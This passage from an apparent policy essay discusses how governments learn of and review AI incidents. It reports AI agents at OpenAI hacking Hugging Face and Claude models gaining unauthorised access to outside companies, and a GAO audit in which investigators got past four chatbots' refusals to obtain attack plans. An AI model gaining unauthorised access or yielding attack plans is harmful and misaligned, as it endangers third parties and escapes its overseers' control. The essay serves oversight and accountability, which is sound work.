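It is unclear which agencies OpenAI itself told. The company's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the maker of Artifactory, but no government agency. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to say whether OpenAI had contacted it, and that the National Cyber Director's office had not answered the same question by 23 July. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation.

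The most interesting gap in what is publicly known is whether anyone told CAISI about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 when the alerts came, and OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer questions. The experts may not have heard about the alerts, since OpenAI says that even the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

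The visible federal response came later, in October, when CAISI, CISA and the NSA issued their voluntary practices on escaped agents and the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor could not use these facts to calculate the time to first notice from OpenAI or the time to decision.

OpenAI's disclosure also helped uncover incidents at Anthropic, which then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office. An outside vendor had mistakenly left the models with internet access. Measuring time only from when someone notices a problem would leave out those months, so auditors should also record when the problem began.

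CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) argues that the government has no established channel for assessing models that companies use only internally. It recommends that the White House extend the framework under Executive Order 14409 to powerful internal models, and that Congress require companies to report incidents involving them. These changes would address a real gap, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

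### An outside audit of commercial models

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, tested the models directly in spring 2026 at the request of Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives the title of the GAO's report as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

Investigators tested four widely used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling their developers. They randomly assigned two to tests about planning a bombing meant to kill many people and two to tests about planning an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms blocked some attempts, such as by refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators got around these measures. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that each platform provided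 usable information in less than 12 hours of testing.

The plans included specific targets, and most suggested a time. GAO checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate. GAO also found mistakes. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions misplaced roads in one plan and, in another case, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

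The audit is good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of how much the platforms would help a terrorist, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline for what people could do without a model. The company also said GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, and GAO agreed.

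GAO said it would send copies of its report to congressional committees, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans an early hearing on AI risks. But the report makes no recommendations to agencies because it reviews private companies' products, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains. Federal law normally requires an agency to tell Congress what it will do about a GAO recommendation, but this report gave agencies none to respond to.

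The findings also took at least five months to become public. The tests took place in the spring, and GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. By then the developers had changed their products. OpenAI tried the prompts on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to three answers OpenAI considered failures. In October Anthropic was still asking for enough detail to reproduce the results.

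GAO could do more by auditing the agencies. It could trace what happened to every urgent finding that CAISI sent in a year. It could start by checking when the Energy Department and CISA learned of GAO's own finding that two chatbots had helped plan attacks on the grid.

### Reviews after an incident

Egan and colleagues recommend a mechanism for reviewing incidents and learning from them. The OpenAI case shows why it matters who sets the terms of such a review. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR says it accepted no payment. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

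But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. This left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The reviewers did not establish when OpenAI first knew about the unauthorised behaviour, or examine how the company had investigated it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, also complained that the reviewers could not question the research model.

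Congress can demand more than an invited reviewer can, but it doesn't always get what it asks for. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of the incident and called its 31 August reply "insufficient" because it did not include them (Casar, 2026). A congressional investigation is also partly a political contest, which gives a company reason to say as little as possible.

A standing review board would probably do better. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The government had a rough equivalent for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A board for AI would need the power to obtain logs, and members with security clearances.

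The board should also examine what the government did. CAISSI could lend experts to the board but shouldn't lead it, because the board would often have to ask whether CAISSI had missed something. Until such a board exists, the Commerce Department's inspector general could review how CAISSI and BIS handled a finding, though not what the NSA or the White House did with it.

### Counting false alarms

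If officials judge testers by how fast they send warnings, testers may send them before checking the results. They may also send too many, since nobody can blame them for a danger they reported. Policy agencies could improve their times by restricting models hastily, or by rejecting every finding on the day it arrives. It is therefore unsafe to measure speed without also measuring accuracy.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a false alarm. That depends on whether the finding was correct and whether the model added anything to what people could already do, not on whether an attack followed. If CISA tells hospitals to repair a flaw and they do, the warning may have prevented an attack.

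Suppose CAISSI sends 20 urgent warnings in a year (the numbers are again invented). Twelve hold up, three are wrong, and five are correct but describe something that public models could already do. The false alarm rate is 15% if only the wrong warnings count and 40% if the redundant ones count too. An auditor should report both figures, because repeating tests would reduce the number of wrong warnings, while comparing models would reduce the number of redundant ones.

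The auditor should also record the effects of each false alarm. A false alarm may only waste an hour on a phone call, but it can do serious harm if it takes a popular model offline for weeks. Testers should therefore be free to give an early warning by phone, as long as they say they haven't confirmed it. They could also attach a probability to each warning. Over several years, about 70% of the warnings they rated 70% likely to be right should prove right. If only 30% do, agencies will know to discount the testers' warnings.

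Missed warnings should be counted separately from false alarms, because a testing office that never warned anyone would raise no false alarms. For example, a count of false alarms would not include the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents running the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face.
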